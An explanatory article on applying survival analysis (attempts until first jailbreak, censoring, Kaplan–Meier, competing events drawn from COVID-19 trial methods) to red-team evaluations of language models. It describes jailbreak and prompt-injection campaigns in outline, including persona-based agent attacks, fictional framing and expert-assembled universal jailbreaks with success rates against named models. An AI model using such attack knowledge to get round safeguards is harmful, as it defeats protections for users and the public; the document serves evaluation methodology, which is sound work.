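# Counting attempts until the first successful jailbreak: survival analysis and censoring in red-team evaluations

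## What does it mean to count attempts until the first successful jailbreak?

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as instructions for making a weapon or a letter meant to defraud someone. A user who rewords the request, presents it as part of a story or asks again will sometimes get the answer anyway. Red-teaming is the organised search for such failures. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as structured testing, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system.

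Most red teams publish the percentage of requests on which an attack worked. They could also record how many attempts each request took until the first success, and analyse those counts with survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until a patient recovers, relapses or dies. Survival analysis is useful here mainly because it has an established way to handle cases where the event has not happened by the end of the study. Red-team tests of a well-defended model consist largely of such cases.

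### Requests, attempts and judges

A request is one harmful goal from a test set, and rewording it does not make it a new request. Testers usually follow each request over time, as a clinical trial follows a patient. An attempt is one try at a request and ends in a scored response. The budget is the maximum number of attempts, or amount of effort, that the tester allows for each request.

To count successes, we define a jailbreak as a response that fulfils a request the model should have refused, according to a stated criterion. NIST's glossary instead uses the word for the attack itself, a prompt intended to get around restrictions on what a model may output. Under our definition, a judge decides whether a response meets the criterion. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes the response and the original request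 and returns 1 or 0. The judge can be a person, a second language model or a crude search for phrases like "I cannot".

Counts of attempts until the first jailbreak are comparable only if they use the same unit, and studies define an attempt differently. In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) sends the same prompt word for word up to ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Each attempt in their study is a whole strategy, made up of an invented persona and a step-by-step plan, which an automated attacker pursues for up to ten turns of conversation. They also allow ten attempts, but their third may begin after twenty messages to the model, whereas Topol's third attempt is the third message.

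### Success rates and what they leave out

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks when the usual figure is a share of goals. ASR@k is the share of requests that yield at least one jailbreak within k attempts, which makes the attempt budget explicit.

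The share of attempts that succeed can be much smaller than the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic reports both figures for prompt injection in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. Prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads, so it differs from a jailbreak, but the counting is the same. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With the model's extended thinking switched on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, and 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The model would look much safer to a reader who saw only the first figure than to one who saw only the second.

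More attempts mean more chances. If every attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of p = 0.01, where the chance of at least one success rises from 1% for one attempt to about 60% for ninety, although no single attempt becomes more effective. They also put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, without any attack. A judge scored how specific and convincing the answers were. It found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests.

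An ASR is hard to interpret without its budget, and comparing ASRs across different budgets is even less informative. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 against a Llama 2 model and a rival attack scored 0.31. The first figure came from 392 sampled responses per request and the second from one. A request with a 1% chance of producing a jailbreak on any one try has about a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392. They liken the comparison to a drug trial that reports two-year survival for one group and three-year survival for the other. The ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B flipped when Nguyen and colleagues limited both to five responses per request. An attack that rewrites the prompt had led one that uses a fictional scenario by 64% to 32%, but under the limit it trailed by 16% to 66%. They note that the rewriting attack also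 lost four of its five starting points in the change, so the budget alone may not explain the whole reversal.

Fixing the budget removes that problem, but the success rate still doesn't show how many attempts each jailbreak took. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 requests up to ten times on two models. Model A is jailbroken on 60 requests, always on the first attempt, and model B on 60, always on the tenth. Both have an ASR@10 of 60%, but an attacker who stops after five attempts per request gets 60 jailbreaks from A and none from B. A provider that watches for repeated suspicious requests can also see nine failed attempts before each jailbreak of B, and none before a jailbreak of A. Talokar and colleagues' main criticism of plain success rates is that they ignore the resources an attack takes.

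Reporting only ASR@1 has the opposite problem. Suppose one model always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, while another complies with each request on 20% of attempts. Both score 20% on a single attempt, but after 49 attempts the first still scores 20% and the second scores nearly 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied how randomly Llama 2 models choose their words. The single-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, while the rate of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the randomness.

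The obvious remedy is to report the whole curve of success against budget, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, adds that testers should choose their budgets before the evaluation so that nobody can pick the most flattering point afterwards. It also treats a budget curve as a description of one attack and one judge, never of the model alone.

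### From a success rate to a waiting time

Survival analysis derives the same curve by starting from T, the number of the attempt at which a request first yields a jailbreak. T is random, so it may differ if the test is repeated. Two functions describe its distribution.

The survival function S(k) is the probability that T is larger than k, meaning that the first k attempts at the request all fail. Its complement, 1 − S(k), is the probability of a jailbreak by attempt k, which ASR@k estimates. Talokar and colleagues plot this complement and call it the discovery function.

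The hazard h(k) is the probability that the first success comes at attempt k, given that the request resisted all the attempts before it:

h(k) = P(T = k | T ≥ k).

To last through k attempts a request has to get past each of them in turn, so

S(k) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(k)).

If the hazard is the same number p at every attempt, the product simplifies to (1 − p)^k, and the formula for K attempts above is one minus that. The general product also holds when the hazard varies. Model A's hazard is 0.6 at the first attempt and zero afterwards, while model B's is zero until the tenth attempt, when it is 0.6. The hazard and survival functions both show this difference, which ASR@10 does not capture.

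Often the tester never observes T. If a request resists all ten attempts in a budget of ten, the tester knows only that T is greater than 10. The eleventh attempt might have succeeded, or the thousandth, or none at all. Statisticians call this right-censoring, which means that follow-up ends before the event and the observed time is only a lower limit. A budget in money has the same effect. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attacks on four leading models to find the price of a reliable jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took less than $300 to jailbreak. The attacks found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test puts no upper limit on their price.

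A data file for survival analysis therefore has two entries per request. *SurvPFN* (2026), a paper on prediction models for survival data, uses C for the time at which observation of a case would end even without the event. The first entry is the smaller of T and C, and the second is 1 if the event came first and 0 if the censoring did. C may be the planned end of follow-up or an earlier drop-out, which in a red-team test would be a spent budget or a run that breaks off early.

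### Eight requests, worked through

Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way to estimate S(k) from such data in 1958. At each attempt, let n be the number of requests still at risk, meaning those still being tested that have not yet produced a jailbreak, and let d be the number of these that produce one on that attempt. The share that gets past the attempt without a jailbreak is 1 − d/n. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of S(k) is the product of these shares over all attempts up to and including k.

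Say a red team has eight requests and a budget of ten attempts for each. The model complies with four of the requests, at attempts 1, 1, 3 and 7. The run for a fifth request has produced no jailbreak when it aborts after attempt 4, perhaps because a server went down. The other three runs reach attempt 10 without a success.

| Attempt | At risk (n) | First jailbreaks (d) | 1 − d/n | Estimated S(k) |
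|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.750 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.833 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.469 |
| 8 to 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.469 |

The aborted run is one of the five requests at risk at attempt 4, because it faced that attempt, and it leaves the count before attempt 5. Its removal doesn't lower the curve directly, but it reduces the number of requests at risk when the jailbreak occurs at attempt 7 from five to four. The result is S(10) = 6/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.469, or an estimated ASR@10 of 53%.

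Deleting the aborted run leaves three survivors out of seven, or 0.43, and makes the model look weaker than it is. A run can abort after the fourth attempt only if the first four attempts failed, so the three requests that fell at attempts 1 and 3 could not have been deleted for this reason. Deletion therefore removes only resistant requests. It raises the estimated hazard at the first attempt from 2/8 to 2/7, although the first-attempt results are the same.

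The other shortcut is to count the aborted run as safe, since it produced no jailbreak. That gives four out of eight, or 0.50, and makes the model look stronger, because it counts six attempts that nobody made as failed attempts. One of the four requests that continued past attempt 4 later produced a jailbreak, and the aborted one might have too.

The methods differ in how much of a survivor they count the aborted request as. Four requests went on past attempt 4 and three of them lasted to the end, so Kaplan–Meier in effect counts the aborted one as three quarters of a survivor, which gives (3 + 0.75)/8 = 0.469. Counting it as safe makes it a whole survivor. Deleting it is equivalent to counting it as 3/7 of a survivor, the survival rate of the other seven requests from the first attempt, which ignores the four attempts it resisted.

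The three-quarters figure is justified only if the aborted request resembles the four that reached the same point and continued. That seems reasonable if the server failed. If the tester quit because the request looked hopeless, the request was probably harder to jailbreak than the others, and 0.469 is too low. Statisticians call this informative censoring, and the Kaplan–Meier method cannot correct for it.

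A third mistake is to average only the successes, which leaves out the requests that took longest. The four jailbreaks took three attempts on average, but the estimated survival curve for all eight requests does not drop below one half until attempt 7, so the median waiting time is seven attempts.

With a single aborted run, the two shortcuts stay within a few points of the Kaplan–Meier figure, though eight requests are far too few for a serious estimate. The gap widens as more runs break off early. If none do and every request has the same budget, the gap disappears, because the product simplifies to the share of requests that survived. Topol stopped each run at the first jailbreak or after ten attempts, so Phi-3 Mini's ASR of 0.52 and estimated S(10) of 0.48 add up to 1. At the last attempt, the survival method therefore added nothing to the ordinary success rate. It did show how survival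 fell over the earlier attempts, with S(5) already down to 0.57.

### What has to hold for the method to work

The arithmetic is the same for patients and for requests. Anyone who uses it on jailbreaks has to answer two questions, and the first is whether the other clinical methods also apply. Many of the same problems arise in trials of time to recovery. Some patients leave early, and others die and so can no longer recover (a competing event, which must be handled differently from censoring). But an illness progresses on its own, whereas a red-team test advances only when the attacker acts, and the attacker may design the fifth attempt around the reply to the fourth.

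Kaplan–Meier does not require attempts at the same request to be independent, because each factor in its product is calculated only from requests that resisted all earlier attempts. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^K requires both independence and a fixed p, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that it may not describe adaptive attacks or requests of unequal difficulty. In Anthropic's coding test, with p = 0.0056 and 200 attempts per scenario, the formula predicts a success in about 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in 13. Because the successes were concentrated in a minority of scenarios, calculating ASR@200 from the per-attempt rate would have given about twice the actual figure.

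Kaplan–Meier assumes that the reason a run ends early is unrelated to how soon a jailbreak would have come. The usual margins of error around the curve also assume that the requests are independent. If the same trick works on four of the eight requests because they are four wordings of one goal, the red team has found something closer to one weakness than to four.

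## How do clinical trials analyse time to recovery when some patients die or leave first?

Testing whether a drug prevents deaths takes a very large trial, because most patients survive with or without it. Many trials of COVID-19 treatments in 2020 therefore measured how many days hospital patients took to recover. Their statisticians had to decide how to count patients who died before recovering. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is wrong if they treat a death like a red-team run cut short by a server failure.

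Analysing time to recovery avoids having to choose one day on which to check every patient. COVID-19 can clear up within days or last for weeks, so a comparison on day 14 might miss the period in which a drug helps. Dodd and colleagues simulated such trials in *Endpoints for randomized controlled clinical trials for COVID-19 treatments* (2020) and found that the power of a fixed-day comparison, its chance of detecting a real benefit, depended heavily on the day chosen.

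### The ACTT-1 trial

The Adaptive COVID-19 Treatment Trial, or ACTT-1, tested the antiviral drug remdesivir on adults in hospital whose infection had reached the lower airways. *Remdesivir for the Treatment of Covid-19* (Beigel, Tomashek and colleagues, 2020) reports the final results. The investigators randomly assigned 541 patients to remdesivir and 521 to a placebo, for up to ten days. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who received which.

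Patients counted as recovered on the first day that they either left hospital or stayed there only for infection control. This included patients who went home with an oxygen supply. The investigators had first planned to compare the two groups' condition on day 15, but they switched to time to recovery after outside evidence suggested that the illness could last longer than expected. The trial's statisticians proposed the change when only 72 patients had enrolled, and they had seen no outcome data.

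The median time to recovery was 10 days with remdesivir and 15 days with placebo. The rate ratio for recovery was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.12 to 1.49. Roughly speaking, a patient who had not yet recovered was 29% more likely to recover on any given day with remdesivir than with placebo. By day 29, an estimated 11.4% of the remdesivir group and 15.2% of the placebo group had died. The hazard ratio for death was 0.73, but its interval ran from 0.52 to 1.03, so the trial did not establish whether remdesivir reduces deaths.

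Those medians describe all the patients, including the ones who died. Half of everyone assigned to remdesivir had recovered by day 10. The average recovery time among only those who recovered would be a different number.

### Still ill, lost to follow-up or dead

A trial can end without a recorded recovery for a patient in several ways. In the simplest case, the patient is still ill when the trial ends on day 28. This is ordinary right-censoring, as when a request has not produced a jailbreak by the end of its attempt budget, and the investigators have observed the patient for the whole period they planned to study.

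When a patient withdraws on day 12, no one knows whether he or she would have recovered on day 13 or not at all. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates what would have happened from the patients who remain under observation. Interim analyses include many patients with unknown outcomes, because those who enrolled late have been followed for only a few days. *How to Quantify and Interpret Treatment Effects in Comparative Clinical Studies* (McCaw, Tian and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the data behind ACTT-1's first report of May 2020, observation ended early for this reason in 301 of 1,059 patients, while only 17 patients had left the trial.

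When a patient dies before recovering, the investigators know that they did not recover by day 28 and never will, so no outcome data are missing. Death is a competing event because it makes the outcome of interest impossible, as an account ban before the first jailbreak can in a red-team test.

If the outcome were relapse, researchers could avoid the problem by counting relapse or death, whichever came first, as a single bad event. McCaw and colleagues point out that this does not work for recovery, because the combined event would group a good outcome with death.

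### Why the date of death is the wrong place to stop

Suppose a trial follows ten patients for 28 days. Four recover on day 6, two die on day 10, two more recover on day 15 and two are still ill at the end. Six of the ten have recovered, so the correct share recovered is 60%. The table gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate of that share, first with each death censored on day 10 and then with the dead patients counted as not recovered until day 28.

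| Day | What happens | At risk if the dead leave | Estimated share recovered | At risk if the dead stay | Estimated share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 recover | 10 | 40% | 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 2 die | 6 | 40% | 6 | 40% |
| 15 | 2 recover | 4 | 70% | 6 | 60% |
| 28 | 2 still ill | 2 | 70% | 4 | 60% |

Censoring at the date of death gives a recovery probability of 1 − (6/10 × 2/4) = 70%. Half of the four patients who were alive and ill on day 15 recovered that day, and Kaplan–Meier assumes that the two who died would have recovered at the same rate. It counts each of them as half a recovery, which adds one recovery to the six that happened. This assumption might be reasonable if the two patients had moved to another hospital, but it is false because they died.

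Grein and colleagues made this mistake in an early report on remdesivir, which had no control group. According to Beyersmann, Friede and Schmoor (2021), *Design aspects of COVID-19 treatment trials*, the report estimated that 84% of patients had improved by day 28, although only 36 of the 53 (68%) had. Letters to the journal and the reply to them revealed that the analysis had censored deaths at the time of death. Deaths may not explain the whole gap, because the raw 68% would be too low if some patients had not finished their 28 days. But censoring deaths at the time of death can only make the estimate too high, and the error grows with the number of deaths.

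Dodd and colleagues recommend treating the recovery time of a patient who dies as infinite. Because this exceeds 28 days, the patient is recorded the same way as someone who is still ill on the last day. The ACTT-1 investigators did this, as did those of two other prominent 2020 trials, one of remdesivir in China and one of the drug combination lopinavir–ritonavir. It remains current practice. *Antiviral treatment in adult patients hospitalized for influenza* (2025), the protocol for a trial of the flu drug baloxavir, counts a death before improvement as a failure to improve and censors it at day 30.

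Deng and Zhou (2021), in *Caution About Truncation-By-Death in Clinical Trial Statistical Analysis*, object to the practice because they think a patient who has died should not count as censored on any day. The word "censored" is misleading here, since it normally means that the event may still happen after observation stops. The calculation is easier to defend. If everyone else is followed to day 28, keeping patients who died in the count gives the share of all patients who have recovered, without assuming that anyone could recover after death.

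### Cumulative incidence and the Fine–Gray hazard

The quantity in the last column of the table has a name, the cumulative incidence of recovery. If T is now the day on which a patient either recovers or dies, whichever comes first, then

F(t) = P(T ≤ t and the patient recovered).

The remaining 1 − F(t) includes both patients who have died and patients who are alive but still ill. By day 28 in the example, 60% of patients have recovered, 20% have died and 20% are still ill.

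The Aalen–Johansen estimator is the standard way to estimate F(t). For each day, it multiplies the share of patients who are alive and still ill just beforehand by the fraction of them who recover that day, and adds up the results. Day 6 contributes 1 × 4/10 = 0.40. On day 15, 40% of the original patients are alive and ill and half of them recover, which contributes 0.40 × 2/4 = 0.20. The total is 0.60, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate when patients who die are kept in the count.

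Beyersmann and colleagues explain that the two always agree when the investigators follow all the other patients to the last day. The same change to the data file turns other standard tools into their competing-event versions. The log-rank test, which checks whether events come faster in one group than in another, becomes Gray's test, which compares cumulative incidences. The Cox model, the usual method for estimating a hazard ratio, becomes the model Jason Fine and Robert Gray published in 1999. The COVID-19 trialists who kept patients who died in the count to day 28 were doing a competing-event analysis.

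Fine and Gray's model uses an unusual hazard, the subdistribution hazard. An ordinary hazard of recovery is the chance of recovering on a given day among patients who are alive and still ill. The subdistribution hazard is the chance of recovering among everyone who has not yet recovered, including the dead. On day 15 of the example the ordinary hazard is 2/4 = 0.50 and the subdistribution hazard is 2/6 = 0.33. If A is the share of all patients who are alive and ill just before that day, and D is the share who have died without recovering, then

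subdistribution hazard = ordinary hazard ÷ (1 + D/A).

With A = 0.4 and D = 0.2, this is 0.50 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33.

Including the dead lets statisticians calculate the cumulative incidence directly from the subdistribution hazard, by the same multiplication that turns an ordinary hazard into a survival function. If one drug has the higher subdistribution hazard throughout, more of its patients will have recovered by every later date. A higher ordinary hazard of recovery doesn't guarantee this, because the number who recover also depends on how many die first. But no actual patient faces the subdistribution hazard of 0.33 on day 15, since the risk is 0.50 for the living and zero for the dead. Beyersmann and colleagues report that other statisticians have repeatedly questioned whether such a quantity should be called a hazard. The formula also shows that a drug can raise the subdistribution hazard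 just by preventing deaths, even if the living recover no faster.

Living patients who drop out before day 28 complicate the analysis further. Suppose that one of the two patients who were still ill at the end of the example had instead left the trial on day 12. On day 15 the count then includes three living patients and two dead ones, and simple Kaplan–Meier gives 1 − (6/10 × 3/5) = 64%. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 0.40 + 0.40 × 2/3 = 67%. Kaplan–Meier is too low because it estimates the missing patient's outcome from all five patients in the count, including the two dead ones, even though the missing patient was known to be alive on day 12.

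Fine and Gray correct for this by reducing the weight of the dead as living patients drop out. One of the four living patients left on day 12, so from then on each dead patient counts as three quarters of a person. The number at risk on day 15 is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5, and the estimate becomes 1 − 0.6 × (1 − 2/4.5) = 67%, which matches Aalen–Johansen. An interim analysis allows a simpler solution. The statistician can work out from each patient's enrolment date when follow-up would have ended, and remove patients who died from the count at that point.

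McCaw and colleagues criticized the curves in ACTT-1's first report because many patients had incomplete follow-up. They reconstructed the individual data from the published graphs and estimated the cumulative incidence properly. The new curves were very close to the originals except at the latest times, and the trial's conclusion did not change. They warn that the error could be severe in sicker populations, where more than 30% of patients may die within a short time, or in trials with longer follow-up and more dropouts.

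### One ratio or a recovery curve

After accounting for deaths, investigators still have to summarize the difference between two groups. Dodd and colleagues favour the hazard ratio, which they call the recovery rate ratio because recovery is a good outcome. It is the hazard of recovery in one group divided by the hazard in the other, and the Cox model assumes that this ratio stays the same throughout follow-up. The ratio uses the timing of every recovery, and it rises when patients in the first group recover sooner or when more of them recover. In their simulations, this kind of analysis had reasonable power even compared with a fixed-day test on the best possible day, which nobody knows in advance for a new disease. Lori Dodd was also an investigator on ACTT-1, which used this measure.

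McCaw and colleagues consider the ratio hard to interpret. In the preliminary data it was 1.32, which a reader could easily misread as a 32% higher chance of recovery on remdesivir. By day 15, 60% of the remdesivir group and 50% of the placebo group had recovered, a relative difference of 20%. By day 28 the shares were 74% and 70%, a relative difference of about 6%. A ratio also doesn't show how fast patients recovered unless the reader knows the placebo group's rate, and doubling a very small daily chance of recovery helps few patients.

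They would publish the cumulative incidence curves and summarize each by the area under it up to day 28, which is the average number of days that patients spent recovered. Someone who recovers on day 7 contributes 21 days, and someone who dies or is still ill on day 28 contributes none. The remdesivir group averaged 14.1 recovered days and the placebo group 11.9, a difference of 2.2 days with an interval from 0.89 to 3.52. Intensive-care researchers count ventilator-free days the same way.

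The area also gives an average waiting time. An average of 14.1 recovered days out of 28 means 13.9 days without recovery, if each death counts as the full 28. Statisticians call this a restricted mean because it ignores what happens after a chosen date. Yin, Zhang and Jin (2020), in *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials*, calculated restricted mean times to recovery from the published ACTT-1 curves. With a limit of 30 days, they found that remdesivir shortened the mean wait by 2.7 days (interval 1.2 to 4.0). A restricted mean can also compare two language models under a fixed budget.

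On ACTT-1 the choice of summary hardly matters, since the ratio and the areas both clearly favour remdesivir. But the curves also show what share of patients had recovered by day 28, which the ratio does not. The gap on that day was 4.7 percentage points, with an interval from −2.8 to 11.6, so the preliminary data showed that patients recovered sooner but not that more of them recovered within four weeks. A doctor short of hospital beds might value the faster recovery highly, while a patient might care more about recovering at all. The curves therefore seem better to publish, with the rate ratio as a test of whether they differ. Neither the curves nor the ratio distinguishes a patient who died from one who is still in hospital on day 28. For this reason, Beyersmann and colleagues require a successful treatment to make recovery faster and more likely without raising mortality, and they want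 trialists to analyse deaths separately.

### Nine methods compared

How much the handling of deaths matters depends on how many patients die. Li, Gleason and colleagues (2022) tested this by simulation in *Handling death as an Intercurrent event in time to recovery analysis*. They ran three standard survival methods twice each, once censoring patients who died at the date of death and once censoring them at the end of follow-up. They also ran three methods designed for competing events, making nine analyses in total.

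Each simulated trial had 360 patients, half given the drug and half in a control group. The simulations varied the typical recovery time, the drug's effect on recovery, the death rate in the control group (5%, 15% or 25%) and the drug's effect on deaths. Each of the 135 combinations was simulated 10,000 times. The methods produce different kinds of estimate, so Li and colleagues compared how often each one showed a statistically significant benefit. A drug with no effect would pass their threshold 2.5% of the time by chance.

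When 5% of patients died, the choice of method made little difference, at most ten percentage points. The methods differed most clearly when 25% died and the drug cut the hazard of death to a quarter but did not speed recovery among the living. The competing-event methods, and the standard methods that kept patients who died in the analysis until the end of follow-up, found a benefit in up to 18% of trials. The methods that censored patients at their date of death found one in 2.5%, no more often than for a drug with no effect.

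Whether 18% is a success or an error depends on the question. The drug in this simulation increases the number of patients who recover, because more of them live long enough to do so, and Li and colleagues count that as a real effect. A researcher who wants to know only whether the drug speeds up recovery in living patients would call the same results false alarms. *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* (2025) advises trialists to decide what role death plays in their question before choosing a method to answer it.

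Counting patients who die as still at risk can also reduce statistical power. When a drug speeds recovery but has no effect on deaths, the same share of each group stays at risk with no chance of recovering, which dilutes the difference between the groups. In those simulations, methods that censored patients at the date of death detected the benefit slightly more often, but they detected it less often when the drug also prevented a fair number of deaths. Li and colleagues found no method that was best in every scenario.

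They also simulated patients for whom early death and slow recovery tended to go together, as they plausibly do in a real hospital. Censoring at the date of death then performed worse the more deaths the drug prevented. The likely reason is that a life-saving drug keeps frail patients alive, and frail patients recover slowly. These survivors lower the treated group's recovery rate, while similar patients in the control group die and drop out of the calculation, so the drug's effect on recovery looks smaller than it is.

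### What the methods assume

The usual confidence intervals assume that patients are independent, just as they assume that requests are, but one hospital's decisions can affect many of its patients at once. ACTT-1 counted discharge as recovery, and a hospital that needed beds might have discharged many patients in the same week. The trial randomized patients within each site, which keeps such decisions from favouring one treatment. Patients at the same site are still not independent, so the interval around a single recovery curve can be too narrow.

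The analysis also assumes that censoring is not informative. This is plausible when observation stops because the investigators closed the database on a certain date, but less safe when a patient withdraws, since people may leave because they feel better or because they are getting worse. The investigators cannot tell which from the data, but they can calculate the extremes. In the example with the patient who left on day 12, the share recovered by day 28 is 60% if that patient never recovered and 70% if he or she did, with the estimate of 67% in between. The 17 patients who had left ACTT-1 by its first report were 1.6% of the total, so assumptions about them could change the overall share recovered by at most 1.6 percentage points.

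None of these methods requires the daily chance of recovery to be constant. Li and colleagues repeated their simulations with recovery rates that rose or fell over time, with largely similar results. The analysis can also allow for patients who never recover. Yin and colleagues describe a model with a separate group of patients who never reach the event, however long the trial lasts. In such data, the recovery curve levels off below 100%.

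The Cox and Fine–Gray models assume that the ratio between the two groups' hazards is constant, even if the hazards themselves change. The preliminary ACTT-1 figures allow a rough check of this assumption. If a share F of the placebo group has recovered by some date, a constant ratio of 1.32 implies that a share 1 − (1 − F)^1.32 of the remdesivir group has recovered. At day 15, F was 50%, so the formula predicts 60%, which matches the cumulative incidence that McCaw and colleagues estimated. At day 28, F was 70%, so it predicts 80%, but they estimated 74%. That estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with 80%, and many patients had not yet reached day 28. Still, the pattern would be expected if remdesivir helped mostly in the first two weeks, in which case 1.32 is an average of a larger early effect and a smaller late one.

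## What in a red-team test corresponds to the patient, the start of follow-up and the censored case?

A clinical trial's data file records who each patient is, when follow-up began and why it ended. A red team has to decide what counts as each of these, and different decisions can give different results from the same test.

### The patient

In the simplest design, each request corresponds to a patient. Topol follows 60 requests per model, and Talokar and colleagues follow 176 (44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways). The survival curve then shows the share of harmful goals in the test set that a particular attack has not achieved after k attempts.

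If each request is treated as a patient, the survival curve gives the share of requests that have not yet produced a jailbreak, which can differ from the share of attackers who have failed. Suppose two attackers work on the same ten requests, and one succeeds on all ten while the other fails on all ten. Every request has produced a jailbreak, but only half of the attackers have succeeded. A company needs the figure for requests if it wants to know which harmful answers its model can give, and the figure for attackers if it wants to know how many people its safeguards stop.

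Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, use the attacker as the unit of analysis. They describe how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep the risk of misuse low. Each member of a red team works through a set of harmful requests in any order, which gives one curve per person of requests fulfilled against time spent. The first success is only the first step on this curve, and they need the rest because the harms they consider take many answers over days or weeks. A survival analysis of attackers would therefore need a later event than the first jailbreak, such as the tenth request fulfilled.

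A provider may prefer to follow accounts, since it can see and close them. It would then count how many accounts obtain a harmful answer before it shuts them down. This count can differ from the number of attackers, because one person can hold several accounts.

The model can also be the patient. In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 known techniques into attack variants and ran each variant on many requests. They call a variant a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five risk areas, such as biological weapons. In effect, each variant is one attempt, and the event is the first universal jailbreak. Of 1,000 randomly assembled variants, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who drew variants at random would therefore need about 16 on average to find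 a universal jailbreak for Grok and about 56 for Gemini.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,000 variants, which puts a lower bound on both the number of attempts and the cost. If 0.3% of all possible variants were universal, 1,000 random draws would miss every one of them about 5% of the time. The true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, and finding a universal variant probably takes more than 330 attempts on average.

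### The start of follow-up

ACTT-1 counted days from randomization, although its patients had been ill for different lengths of time. Random assignment made the two groups similar in this respect, so the comparison was still fair. A red-team test doesn't have this protection against differences in how attackers prepared.

Suppose an attacker spends 500 attempts tuning an attack on a freely available model, and it then works on the first try against a commercial one. The record for the commercial model shows a jailbreak at attempt 1. That is the right number for someone who copies the finished attack, but someone who had to invent it would need 501 attempts. This can also distort comparisons between models, because an attack tuned on one model may work better on closely related models than on others.

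The FAR.AI results show how much earlier experience can matter. Besides the random variants, there were 500 that an experienced red-teamer assembled from the same techniques, including the ones that tend to work in practice. Of these, 385 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Random variants that were universal | Expert variants that were universal | Average wait, random | Average wait, expert |
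|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% | 16 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% | 56 | 2.2 |

The expert had learned from earlier attacks what to include, but the count leaves those attacks out. Even the random search relied on earlier work, since Timm and colleagues had already adapted most of the 67 techniques from public sources. Their cost estimates assume an attacker who already has their tools. They write that for anyone else, the estimates show which models are harder to jailbreak but not what a jailbreak would cost.

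Tuning an attack on the target itself can also go uncounted. One attack in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues runs 250 optimization steps and then produces one response for the judge. The rewriting attack in the same comparison collects up to 25 responses from the target, but the final selection considers only five. A run of this attack therefore lasts up to 25 attempts or up to five, depending on how an attempt is defined.

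A late start to follow-up can even make a safeguard look harmful. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked the small open model Vicuna-7B with and without various defences. An automated search for working prompts succeeded in 74% of runs against the undefended model and in 75% when a system prompt encouraged the model to refuse. The difference is well within chance. The comparison was also biased against the defence, because the search against each defended version began with the results of the undefended search and so drew on more attempts.

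Some attempts go unrecorded in the middle of a run. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, reports 2,105 recorded calls, but the software could contact the model up to three times per call, so there could have been as many as 6,315 tries. A retry after a dropped connection need not count as an attempt, because the attacker gains nothing from the failed try, but only a log of the retries would show whether they were all of this kind.

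A tester can avoid most of this confusion by reporting both the attempts made on the target and the attempts made while preparing the attack. The first count is the number of attempts needed by someone who already has the finished attack, and the sum of the two is the number needed by someone starting from nothing.

### When every request gets the same budget

The simplest censored case is a run that uses up its budget of attempts without a success. The tester fixed the budget in advance, so the stopping point does not depend on how close the request was to producing a jailbreak. This makes the censoring non-informative in the statistical sense, and Kaplan–Meier handles it correctly. Topol calls it "informative" in the everyday sense, because a request that resists ten attempts is evidence that the model is robust.

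If all requests have the same budget and no run breaks off early, however, Kaplan–Meier gives exactly the ordinary success rate. To see why, write N for the number of requests, and n(j) and d(j) for the earlier n and d at attempt j. Requests leave the count only by producing a jailbreak, so n(j + 1) = n(j) − d(j). The share that gets past attempt j is then

1 − d(j)/n(j) = n(j + 1)/n(j).

When we multiply these shares, each numerator cancels the next denominator:

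S(k) = n(2)/n(1) × n(3)/n(2) × … × n(k + 1)/n(k) = n(k + 1)/N.

Here n(k + 1) is the number of requests that resisted all k attempts, so the estimate is the share of requests that survived, 1 − ASR@k.

The margin of error simplifies in the same way. The usual variance estimate for a Kaplan–Meier curve, which Major Greenwood published in 1926, is

Var = S(k)² × the sum over attempts 1 to k of d(j) / [n(j) × (n(j) − d(j))].

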